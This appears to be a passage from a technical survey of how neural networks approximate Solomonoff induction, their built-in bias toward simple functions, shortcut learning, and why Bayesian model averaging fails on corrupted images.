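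It approaches $M$ as the three limits rise, but Putnam's argument still applies to it at any fixed limits.

Programs that stop producing output need special treatment, because a network's probabilities always add up to one. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not count the loss past the end of a program's output, which teaches the network to divide all the probability among the symbols. In the earlier example with a silent program, a network trained this way would divide the missing 0.030 between the two symbols and learn probabilities of 0.992 for a 0 and 0.008 for a 1.

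The programs ran on BrainPhoque, a universal computer with seven instructions for moving along a memory tape, raising or lowering the number in the current cell, jumping to another instruction, and printing. Every string of instructions is a valid program. Each program had 200 memory cells and ran for up to 1,000 steps, printing at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs print nothing of interest, and random sampling will practically never find a program that prints the works of Shakespeare, though such programs exist. The researchers made some combinations of instructions more likely than others, which increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold.

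Changing the probabilities with which programs are sampled provably keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, mainly that the new probabilities are computable and that every finite program can still occur. The resulting prior is exactly the ordinary universal prior of some other universal computer. Engineers can therefore favour useful programs, but the theorem also permits bad choices, and critics of Solomonoff induction object to this same freedom.

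### What the networks learned

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five network designs, each in three sizes, on three kinds of data. The most important designs were LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory of fixed size, and Transformers, which can access every earlier symbol in their input. They trained each network on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

The first kind of data came from random prediction trees up to 24 bits deep, for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor. The largest Transformers and LSTMs performed as well as it did, and a Transformer's predictions nearly matched the optimal ones even on an individual sequence. This is the study's best evidence that networks can learn a Bayesian mixture, because the researchers could calculate the optimal predictions for this data.

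The second kind came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and each network had to learn all 15 at once. The largest Transformers did best by a wide margin.

Nobody can calculate the optimal predictions for the third kind of sequence, the output of random programs. The researchers therefore compared the networks' loss with an upper limit on $M$'s loss, the length of the program that printed the sequence. They tightened this limit by removing redundant instructions from each program, and all the networks beat it without seeing the programs. But many programs can print the same output, so $M$'s loss can be lower than the limit. If sixteen 20-bit programs print it, their combined weight is $2^{-16}$, and $M$'s loss is at most 16 bits. A network with a loss of 19 bits would beat the 20-bit limit, but its loss would be at least 3 bits higher than $M$'s.

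Larger networks generally had lower losses on all three kinds of data. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as expected from the theory.

The researchers then took networks trained only on random programs and tested them on the other two kinds of data, algorithmic tasks and prediction trees. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the prediction trees. Both did better than guessing uniformly, though the increase in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small. Random programs contain some patterns that are useful elsewhere, but at this scale, training on them worked much less well than training on the tasks themselves.

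Longer sequences caused a much clearer failure. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the LSTMs' predictions worsened gradually, while the Transformers failed badly. Grau-Moya and colleagues mainly blame positional encodings, which mark each symbol's position in a Transformer's input. Training included no positions beyond 256. Context tree weighting works at any length.

On data from prediction trees, the largest Transformer, the largest LSTM and the exact algorithm behaved almost identically up to symbol 256 and quite differently after it, like $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the modulo-19 example. Genewein and colleagues accept that the Bayesian theory guarantees nothing outside the training distribution, where the network's design determines what it does.

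### A generator that learns which programs to write

A network learns very little from most random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested learning which ones to sample. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two Transformers together from random starting weights. The generator writes programs in a language similar to BrainPhoque, and the learner predicts the bytes that these programs print.

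The difficulty is deciding which programs deserve a reward. The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They chose instead to reward programs that would push the learner further in the direction in which it was already improving. In round $e$, a program with output $y$ earns

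$$r=\bigl|\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\; P_e\odot(\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e)\rangle\bigr|.$$

Here $\theta_e$ are the learner's current weights and $\theta_{e/2}$ are its weights halfway through training so far. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how a change in each weight would affect the loss on $y$, and $P_e$ rescales each weight's contribution as the training algorithm does. Mastered patterns and noise should both score low, because the former produce almost no gradient and the latter produces a gradient unrelated to the learner's past progress. A further penalty keeps the generator close to a fixed prior that favours short programs.

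The trained generator soon produced patterns that random sampling almost never produces. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior and found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The trained generator had produced all four of these missing types by round 512, while the researchers estimate that the fixed prior would need more than 53,000 rounds to produce any one of them.

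They tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. As they used more computation to train the two networks, the learner's loss fell along the curve $E+AC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. A learner trained on programs from the fixed prior improved much more slowly. One trained on sequences from hand-designed grammars did better on text and code but much worse on images, music and speech.

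The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input. It learned to reverse strings with almost perfect accuracy. When the task was to add two numbers, it first guessed common bytes, then tried copying earlier ones, and became less confident when this failed. After about four examples it got the lower four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight it got the upper four right as well. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability.

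This is stronger evidence of transfer than the earlier study provided, since photographs and speech are very different from the output of short programs. A little information leaked from the test data, because the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but they did not use the other kinds of data for this. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes. The exponent $\alpha$ was similar to those for networks trained directly on natural data, but it only describes how fast the loss approaches its floor $E$. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor without natural data, since training on programs cannot teach a network facts about a particular world.

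### What a small training gap can hide

Real training leaves a gap between the network and the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the mixture's guarantee survives when $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\le\eta$, where the gap $\eta$ is the extra loss in bits over a whole sequence. For an environment $\mu$ with prior weight $w$, they prove that the total expected squared error $S(\mu,\rho)$ satisfies

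$$S(\mu,\rho)\le\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\Bigl(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\Bigr).$$

The factor in front is about 1.10. The first term also appears in the bound for the exact mixture, whose total error is at most $\ln 2\cdot\log_2(1/w)$. The second term accounts for imperfect training.

Suppose the gap is 0.01 bits, about what the networks achieved on the coins with changing bias, and the environment has a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The first term is then 20, and the exact mixture's total error is at most about 14. The second term is $0.01\times2^{20}$, or about 10,500. A single prediction adds at most 2 to the squared error, so the total over a few hundred symbols could never reach a limit this large.

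Li and Teng show that the second term is unavoidable. Suppose an environment prints a particular irregular opening and then zeros forever, and the mixture gives this opening a probability of $2^{-20}$. We can build a bad predictor that copies the mixture except after this opening, where it treats the next 10,485 symbols as coin tosses for as long as only zeros follow.

In training, only about one sequence in a million starts with the opening. Each bad prediction adds at most one bit of loss, so the expected extra loss is at most $10{,}485/2^{20}$, or just under 0.01 bits. But in the environment itself, the opening always occurs. The predictor then gives each of 10,485 zeros a probability of one half, which adds 1/2 to the squared error each time, for a total of about 5,200. With a universal prior, the worst-case error grows in proportion to $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$ for infinitely many environments.

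The spoiled predictor is contrived, and ordinary training may never produce one like it. A network that has learned to continue runs of zeros elsewhere would probably do so here too. What the proof rules out is inferring this from a low training loss alone. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs and then checked them, and the rare-opening argument is short enough for a reader to check as well.)

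The extra error is at most $\eta\ln 2$, or about 0.007, when averaged over environments in the same proportions as in training. The spoiled environment adds an error of 5,200, but its weight is one in a million, so it contributes about 0.005 to the average. A benchmark that samples environments as training does would hardly show the failure.

Most uses fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that no environment is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the average error exceeds that of the ideal mixture for the new proportions by at most

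$$\ln 2\,\bigl(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\bigr)^2.$$

With a gap of 0.01 bits, this gives the following limits:

| Change between training and use | $C$ | Limit on the average extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions | 1 | 0.007 |
| Some environments up to 1,024 times as common | 1,024 | 28 |
| Only an environment of weight $2^{-20}$ | 1,048,576 | 7,900 |

In this account, an unfamiliar environment is one that was much rarer in training than it is in use. If it never occurred in training, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. According to Genewein and colleagues, careful prompting cannot fix this. Some prompt can direct an ideally trained network to any task that had positive weight in training, but no prompt can direct it to a task outside the mixture.

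The choice of universal computer also matters more for an approximation than for the exact mixture. If program lengths on two computers differ by at most $c$ bits, the exact mixture loses only about $c$ bits by using the wrong one. For the trained network, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$, so a difference of 10 bits allows a factor of about a million, as in the last row of the table.

One remedy is to train on more sequences from the rare environment. If they make up 1% of the training sequences, and training again comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, the limit falls from 7,900 to about 9. This gives some reason to add synthetic data about important but rare tasks, though someone has to know in advance which tasks those are. Another remedy is to minimise the average of the squared log loss of whole sequences. If training comes equally close to the best value by that measure, the term $\eta/w$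 shrinks to its square root, from about 10,500 to about 100. However, the limit then includes a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence. Li and Teng have not tested this second remedy on real networks.

### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Language models also learn by minimising log loss on sequences from many sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from examples in the input may be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues go further and think these models may be viewed as among the most practical approximations so far. Text, code and mathematics come from many different processes, and a model that predicts all of them well has to infer which process produced its input. Human writing also contains more of the patterns people care about, which random programs rarely produce.

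Any predictor can compress data, because a symbol to which it gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG image format, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC audio format. It evidently found patterns in data quite unlike its training text.

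These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the gigabyte of data it compressed. If we include it, the standard formats compress the data far better. This is a fair objection to using Chinchilla as a compression program, but a weaker one to the claim that it can generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem implies that a long code is no advantage in itself, and Chinchilla's parameters might take up many gigabytes and still contain little information about those particular recordings.

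A more serious objection is that a Transformer cannot run arbitrary programs internally, because it has a fixed context window and performs a limited amount of computation for each symbol. Human writing also does not cover the output of every program. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect a gap to remain between the models and ideal inference, although they think it shrinks as models grow.

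There is also evidence that language models do not always behave like Bayesians. Suppose a Bayesian watching tosses of a coin with unknown bias gives heads a probability of 0.7. The next toss will raise or lower that probability, but the average of the possible new values, weighted by how likely each is, must still be 0.7. Genewein and colleagues cite a study that found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. They reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained model, so the violations measure how far real models are from being perfectly trained.

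The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, since one can attribute any failure to imperfect training. Sterkenburg's objection that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of computer also applies here. There is better support for the narrower claim that training on many sources produces something close to a mixture over those sources. Experiments with coins and prediction trees confirm it where researchers can calculate the exact answer. It is much less clear whether the mixture behind a language model is broad enough to be called "universal".

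How much weight that mixture gives to the environment at hand matters more to a user. A researcher can at least estimate this from a program's length when the training data comes from random programs. Genewein and colleagues note that for internet text it is hard even to define a single task, and so to say where the training distribution ends. Without knowing where it ends, nobody can calculate the ratio $C$ on which Li and Teng's guarantee depends.

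## The preference for simple functions in ordinary neural networks

Researchers gave the networks in the previous section their priors by choosing which programs or coins to train them on. Most networks learn a single task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and nobody gives them an explicit prior. They usually generalise well, even though they often have far more adjustable weights than training examples and so could fit the examples perfectly and still get every new case wrong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, argue that networks generalise well partly because they are biased towards simple functions before any training.

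### Drawing networks at random

They measured the preference on functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits by listing its outputs in order. (With only two input bits, the function "exactly one of them is 1" would be 0110.) There are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

The network had ten layers of 40 units. The researchers drew its weights at random from a bell curve, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. The share of draws that produce a function $f$ is an estimate of its prior $P(f)$, the probability that the untrained network computes it.

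If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice would be less than one in $10^{22}$. Instead, the frequencies were close to

$$P(f)\approx\frac{1}{128\ln 2\times\text{rank}(f)},$$

where the most common function has rank 1. By this formula, it appears in about 1% of draws, and the tenth most common in about 0.1%.

The researchers then compared each function's frequency with its complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which cuts a string into pieces and ends each piece as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. For 128-bit strings, the score is seven times the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The string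 0101... has three pieces (a 0, a 1 and one long copy), so it scores 21. A string of only 0s or only 1s scores 7 by definition. Random strings score as high as 179, more than the 128 bits needed to write them out, so the scores are only a rough guide to program length.

The highest frequencies fell exponentially as complexity rose:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the score and the constants $a$ and $b$ do not depend on the function. This resembles the universal prior, but the formula gives only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

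### Why a weaker preference fails

To test whether this preference causes good generalisation, the researchers varied its strength by changing $\sigma_w$, the spread of the bell curve from which they drew the weights. With a small spread, similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. With a large spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. Mingard and colleagues prove that all functions become equally likely in the limit of infinite width, depth and spread. Changing the spread alters the preference in networks that use the tanh function, which squashes each unit's output into the range from −1 to 1, but has little effect in networks that use ReLU, a more common choice.

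At $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Suppose there are $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, each with a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$. Every level of complexity then has the same total probability. If we weaken the prior to $2^{-0.8K}$, a function of complexity 28 is still $2^{80}$ times as likely as one of complexity 128. But there are $2^{100}$ times as many functions at the higher level, so their total probability is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as large. Likewise, in the real networks, the probability was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity at $\sigma_w=1$, but complex functions had nearly all of it at $\sigma_w=8$.

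The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. $2^{64}$ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one at random gets half of the test inputs wrong on average. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w=1$ made clearly fewer errors than the one with $\sigma_w=8$. It usually found a function simpler than the target, while the other network usually found a more complex one. In a test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the $\sigma_w=1$ network found no functions with a complexity score above about 70, and the $\sigma_w=8$ network found none below it.

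The first network's advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others, but the difference per target can be tiny. Only about one function in a million is at least 20 bits simpler than the most complex functions. A learner that made no errors on those could still satisfy the theorem with an average error of 50.00005% on the rest.

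In another test, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the error of the learner that picks at random, but made little difference to the network with $\sigma_w=1$, because that network rarely learned complex functions anyway. A network that can represent every function may therefore generalise as if it had a small hypothesis class.

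### Predicting what training finds

The training algorithm might instead be responsible for the good results. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. This procedure might favour simple functions even if random weights did not.

Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting the results of training from the prior alone. Applying Bayes' rule to groups of functions with the same complexity gives the approximation

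$$P(K\mid S)\propto P(K)\,F_m(K),$$

where $S$ is the training set and $P(K)$ is the total prior of functions with complexity $K$. The factor $F_m(K)$ is the chance that a function of this complexity fits $m$ random training inputs, estimated from the five such functions closest to the target. The first factor depends only on the untrained network, and the second only on the target and the size of the training set.

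Suppose another function differs from the target on ten of the 128 inputs. A random training set of 64 inputs has about a one in 1,500 chance of missing all ten. The other function can therefore compete with the target on average if its prior is about 1,500 times as large. Under a $2^{-K}$ prior, this means it is about 11 bits simpler. With 100 training inputs, the chance falls to one in 17 million, and the function has to be 24 bits simpler. Small training sets thus favour functions simpler than the target, and the learner gets closer to the target as the training set grows.

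The predictions matched the complexities of the functions that training found, for targets with scores from 31.5 to 143.5. They also worked at $\sigma_w=8$. This helps answer a possible objection to the earlier comparison, that changing the initial weights also changes where training starts. If only the starting point mattered, we would have little reason to expect the prior to predict the results so well. But the method predicts only how complex the learned functions will be, not their outputs for particular inputs. It also doesn't explain why some designs and training settings do several percentage points better than others.

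The evidence from real images is less direct, because there are too many possible functions on them to list. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. They measured a function's complexity by the share of images whose label changes when the image is slightly altered. Increasing the spread of the initial weights made untrained networks compute more complex functions and made trained networks less accurate. When they randomised a quarter or half of the digit labels, which made the target more complex, the advantage of the simpler networks shrank.

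The preference works on such data because the data are fairly simple too. Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that the digit images, each with 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 independent ways. Goldblum and colleagues' compression of real labels, described earlier, also supports the view that the data are simple. They also report that language models tend to generate low-complexity sequences, even with random weights, so the preference does not seem limited to classifiers.

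### Simple functions that networks find hard

Two functions with five input bits show that the preference is not for simplicity in general. The first has the output string 0011 repeated eight times, and the second has 1001 repeated eight times, so both strings compress well. The first function copies the fourth input bit, and the second returns 1 if the fourth and fifth bits are equal. A programmer could write either in one short line.

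The network with $\sigma_w=1$ learned the first function well. The second never appeared in 100 million random draws, and the network generalised less well on it after training on 16 of the 32 inputs. The network did worse than chance on parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is even). Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so a network biased towards giving similar inputs similar outputs will tend to be wrong. When Mingard and colleagues used seven input bits and 100 training examples, the network learned both parity and the repeated 1001 pattern. More data can therefore overcome the bias, at least on a problem this small.

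All three functions have short programs on any ordinary computer, so the universal prior gives them all substantial weight. The network's prior depends on its design, so it gives high weight to some functions with short programs and little to others. Given Sterkenburg's objection, calling this an approximation of Solomonoff induction is not very informative. It is more useful to say that the network has a particular bias that suits many real datasets.

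### Small weights and short programs

Training often adds a further pressure towards simplicity. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. It can even make a network generalise long after it has memorised its training set, an effect called grokking. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs. For any function $f$ that a program can compute on every input,

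$$\min_{\theta}\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p}\sim\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)}.$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the weights of all networks that compute $f$, and $\delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values that a weight can take. The numerator is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power $p$ (ordinary weight decay uses $p=2$). The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as $K(f)$ grows.

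The proof works by counting how much information the weights can hold. Every nonzero weight is at least $\delta$ in size, so the left-hand side is at least the number of nonzero weights, $N$. Each one's position takes about $\log_2N$ bits to specify, so a program of roughly $N\log_2N$ bits can describe the network. For 1,000 nonzero weights, this is about 10,000 bits. To prove the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights and adds a circuit that reads and runs it.

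The theorem requires a network that applies the same layers repeatedly and has a memory that can grow without limit, so that it can run any program. Most ordinary networks are not like this. The theorem also concerns the smallest possible weights and does not show that training will find them. Moreover, the method in the proof comes close to the formula's value only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the method needs about 375,000. Even for a trillion bits, it needs about twice the formula's value.

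If the strength of weight decay suits the task, the network that minimises the training objective compresses the data almost as well as the best program. But the result is a single program, so it lacks the advantage Chernov and colleagues found in weighing all programs. Musat also looked for a match between random weights and the universal prior but did not find one. Among very large networks with independently drawn weights, either almost none have small total weight or almost none produce any output. Mingard and colleagues' finding about random weights may therefore not extend to networks that can run any program.

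### When the simple feature is the wrong one

These results concern new cases from the same source as the training data. Mingard and colleagues chose their training inputs at random, and Musat also assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution when deriving error bounds from small weights. When the source changes, a preference for simplicity can make predictions worse. Shah and colleagues argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks tend to use a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts the training labels equally well.

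In the earlier example of water birds and land birds, suppose that "label by the background" takes 21 bits to describe, "label by the bird's shape" takes 60, and both fit every training photograph. Under a $2^{-K}$ prior, the background rule is $2^{39}$ (about 550 billion) times as likely as the shape rule. More photographs of the same kind will not change this ratio. In the experiments with seven-bit inputs, extra data helped because simpler alternatives made errors on some of it, but here the background rule makes no errors until the environment changes.

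A few exceptions could change the result. Suppose that five of 1,000 training photographs show ducks in fields. A learner that keeps the background rule also has to record which five photographs are exceptions, which takes about 43 bits and brings the total to 64. The 60-bit shape rule is then 16 times as likely as the background rule. With four exceptions, the total would be 56 bits and the background rule would still be more likely. Real networks do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why a handful of unusual examples can affect which rule a network learns more than thousands of typical ones.

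Solomonoff induction would make the same initial error, since it also favours the shorter rule. If these were its only two hypotheses, it would lose about 39 bits on the first duck in a field, then switch to the shape rule as soon as it saw the correct label. A trained classifier usually has fixed weights and computes one function, so it keeps making the error until someone retrains it. (An agent that learned the wrong goal in the video game CoinRun, described later, had a similar problem.)

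*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If engineers have worked on a problem for decades, it probably has no trivial solution, and a trivial solution that seems to work probably depends on a superficial feature. The paper tests this idea with a small network. If the small network does well on a hard task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. The paper also uses the small network to decide how much each example should count when a larger network trains.

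This reverses the usual preference, so it helps only if someone already knows that the problem is hard. It would disfavor $f_1(x)=x$ in the modulo-19 example. Reweighting also needs some examples in which the shortcut fails, so it would not work on a set of bird photographs in which the shortcut always succeeds.

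## Bayesian neural networks on corrupted images

A trained classifier normally keeps one setting of its weights, although many other settings fit the same training data. A Bayesian neural network instead starts with a prior over weights, updates it with Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions of all the networks in the posterior. When researchers computed this average with unusual care, it did worse than a single ordinary network on many kinds of corrupted image. One might expect the average to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, because it is closer to Solomonoff induction, with networks in place of programs.

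### Averaging over weights

Let $w$ stand for all the weights of a network and $D$ for the training data. Bayesian model averaging gives label $y$ for input $x$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_S$ are samples from the posterior. The usual prior is an independent bell curve centred on zero for each weight. With this prior, ordinary training with weight decay amounts to a search for the single setting with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP setting.

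Suppose four sampled networks all fit the training photographs, but give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20 for an odd new photograph. The average is 0.55, which correctly indicates doubt, whereas each network's own prediction is fairly confident. If the animal is a cat, the average has a log loss of 0.86 bits, while the four networks' individual losses have a mean of 1.45 bits. If it isn't a cat, the figures are 1.15 and 2.28 bits. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the average prediction never exceeds the networks' mean log loss, whatever the input.

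Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that averaging the predictions of different solutions should matter most for neural networks, because so many different solutions fit the training data well. These solutions should disagree more on inputs further from the training data. Wilson and Izmailov expected averaging to improve both accuracy and calibration (a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence).

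Early evidence was encouraging. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared Bayesian and other methods under distribution shift on a large scale. All of them became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew, but averages over several separately trained networks were among the most robust. However, a network has far too many weights for anyone to compute the integral exactly, so such tests used approximations that took little compute, and nobody knew how closely these matched the true average.

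### Sampling at any cost

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), regardless of how much computation it took. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. It gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and records where it ends up as a sample. For a 20-layer image network, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and every step used the whole training set. The full run used 512 specialised chips and as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, enough to train about 120,000 ordinary networks.

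The researchers trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested the networks on clean photographs and on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of intensity.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Same answer as HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC average | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% (between HMC runs) |
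| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Langevin sampling, a cheaper method | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |

On clean photographs, the HMC average was the best of these methods. On corrupted ones, it lost its six-point lead over a single network and did much worse than the averages that take less compute. When the corruption was severe, the single network did better than the HMC average.

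Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated the failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Their most striking example is pixelation at the highest intensity, which still leaves the photographs easy for people to recognise. The HMC average classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 69% for the single network.

They also trained smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The following accuracies are for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The mean-field method is an approximation that takes little compute and fits a separate bell curve to each weight.

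| Digits | One ordinary network | Mean-field average | HMC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, gave similar results. With one choice of prior, its HMC average was no more accurate than guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten separately trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the HMC average was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than a single network trained on the same handwritten digits. But when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on another collection of photographs, the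 HMC average was more accurate than the single network, though not the ensemble.

Imperfect sampling may contribute to the failure. In the larger study, different runs had not fully converged to the same distribution over weights, although 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence check. But taking more samples did not help on the brightened digits, where accuracy was 23.7% with 10 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the failure even with a perfect sampler.

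### Weights that the data never constrain

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example. If black counts as zero, the network multiplies the weight on such a pixel by zero every time, so changing that weight changes no prediction on the training set. Call this weight $w_0$ and all the others $w'$. With an independent prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_0,w'\mid D)\;\propto\;p(w_0)\,p(w')\,p(D\mid w').$$

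The data appear only in the last factor, which does not contain $w_0$. The posterior for $w_0$ therefore equals its prior, no matter how many images the network is trained on.

Take a linear model with 100 such inputs and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight, the value that Izmailov and colleagues used for MNIST. In training, these inputs contribute nothing. If a corruption sets all of them to 1, they add the sum of their weights to the output. In a network sampled from the posterior, this sum is random with mean zero and variance

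$$100\times0.1^2=1,$$

so each sampled network's output shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The MAP setting puts each of the 100 weights at zero, where the prior density is highest, and its output does not move at all.

The inequality from the cat example still holds here, but it compares the average with the sampled networks, and the MAP network is very different from a typical sample. A draw of 100 such weights lies at a distance of about 1 from the all-zero setting, and almost no draws fall within half that distance. Each weight is most likely to be near zero, but all 100 are extremely unlikely to be near zero at once. The average can therefore do better than the sampled networks and still do worse than the MAP network.

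In a purely linear model, the random shifts would barely reduce accuracy. They average to zero, so the mean score stays the same and only the uncertainty grows. If a two-class model turns a score of 2 into a probability of 0.88, adding the noise and averaging lowers this to about 0.84, but the model still chooses the same class.

A neural network also applies nonlinear functions, so the noise no longer cancels. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden unit whose other inputs sum to zero would normally output zero, but with noise of standard deviation 1 its average output is about 0.40. Later layers receive hundreds of such distorted values. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, if a formerly constant input becomes large enough, the class a sampled network chooses no longer depends on the rest of the image.

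### Inputs that vary together

Few datasets contain many inputs that never change, but the same argument applies to inputs that always change together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training image. We can write their contribution to a hidden unit as

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

The second term is zero during training, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights, and their difference keeps its prior distribution. MAP sets the difference to zero. If the weights again have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and a corruption makes the two inputs in each of 50 such pairs differ by 2, the sampled networks receive noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same as from the 100 black pixels.

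In general, if a weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set, the posterior is the same as the prior in the corresponding direction of weight space. A convolutional network has the same problem with such dependencies inside the small patches its filters cover.

This explains why some corruptions do more harm than others. Independent noise on every pixel breaks nearly all dependencies between neighbours. Moving a digit sideways leaves the small patches mostly unchanged, and convolutional Bayesian networks still perform well on shifted digits. Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hardly affected the MAP network but badly hurt the HMC average. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

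A very small training set should cause a similar problem even without corruption, since many combinations of pixels will be constant by chance. With 50 training digits, the HMC average classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly and MAP classified 66.4%. With 1,000 training digits, both classified about 90% correctly.

### A prior that follows the data

The repair that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to give the first layer's weights little freedom in directions where the training inputs do not vary. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Their "EmpCov" prior is

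$$p(w^1)=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I),$$

where $w^1$ are the weights into one first-layer unit, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the training inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha\sigma^2+\varepsilon$. This falls to $\varepsilon$ where the inputs are constant. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, for example, the 100 black pixels would add noise of standard deviation 0.1 instead of 1. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, so it does not count the evidence in the labels twice.

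The repair helped most where the theory predicts. It raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, the repaired average was competitive with separately trained networks, but it did worse than a single network when the contrast changed. Neither heavier-tailed priors nor artificially sharpening the posterior solved the problem.

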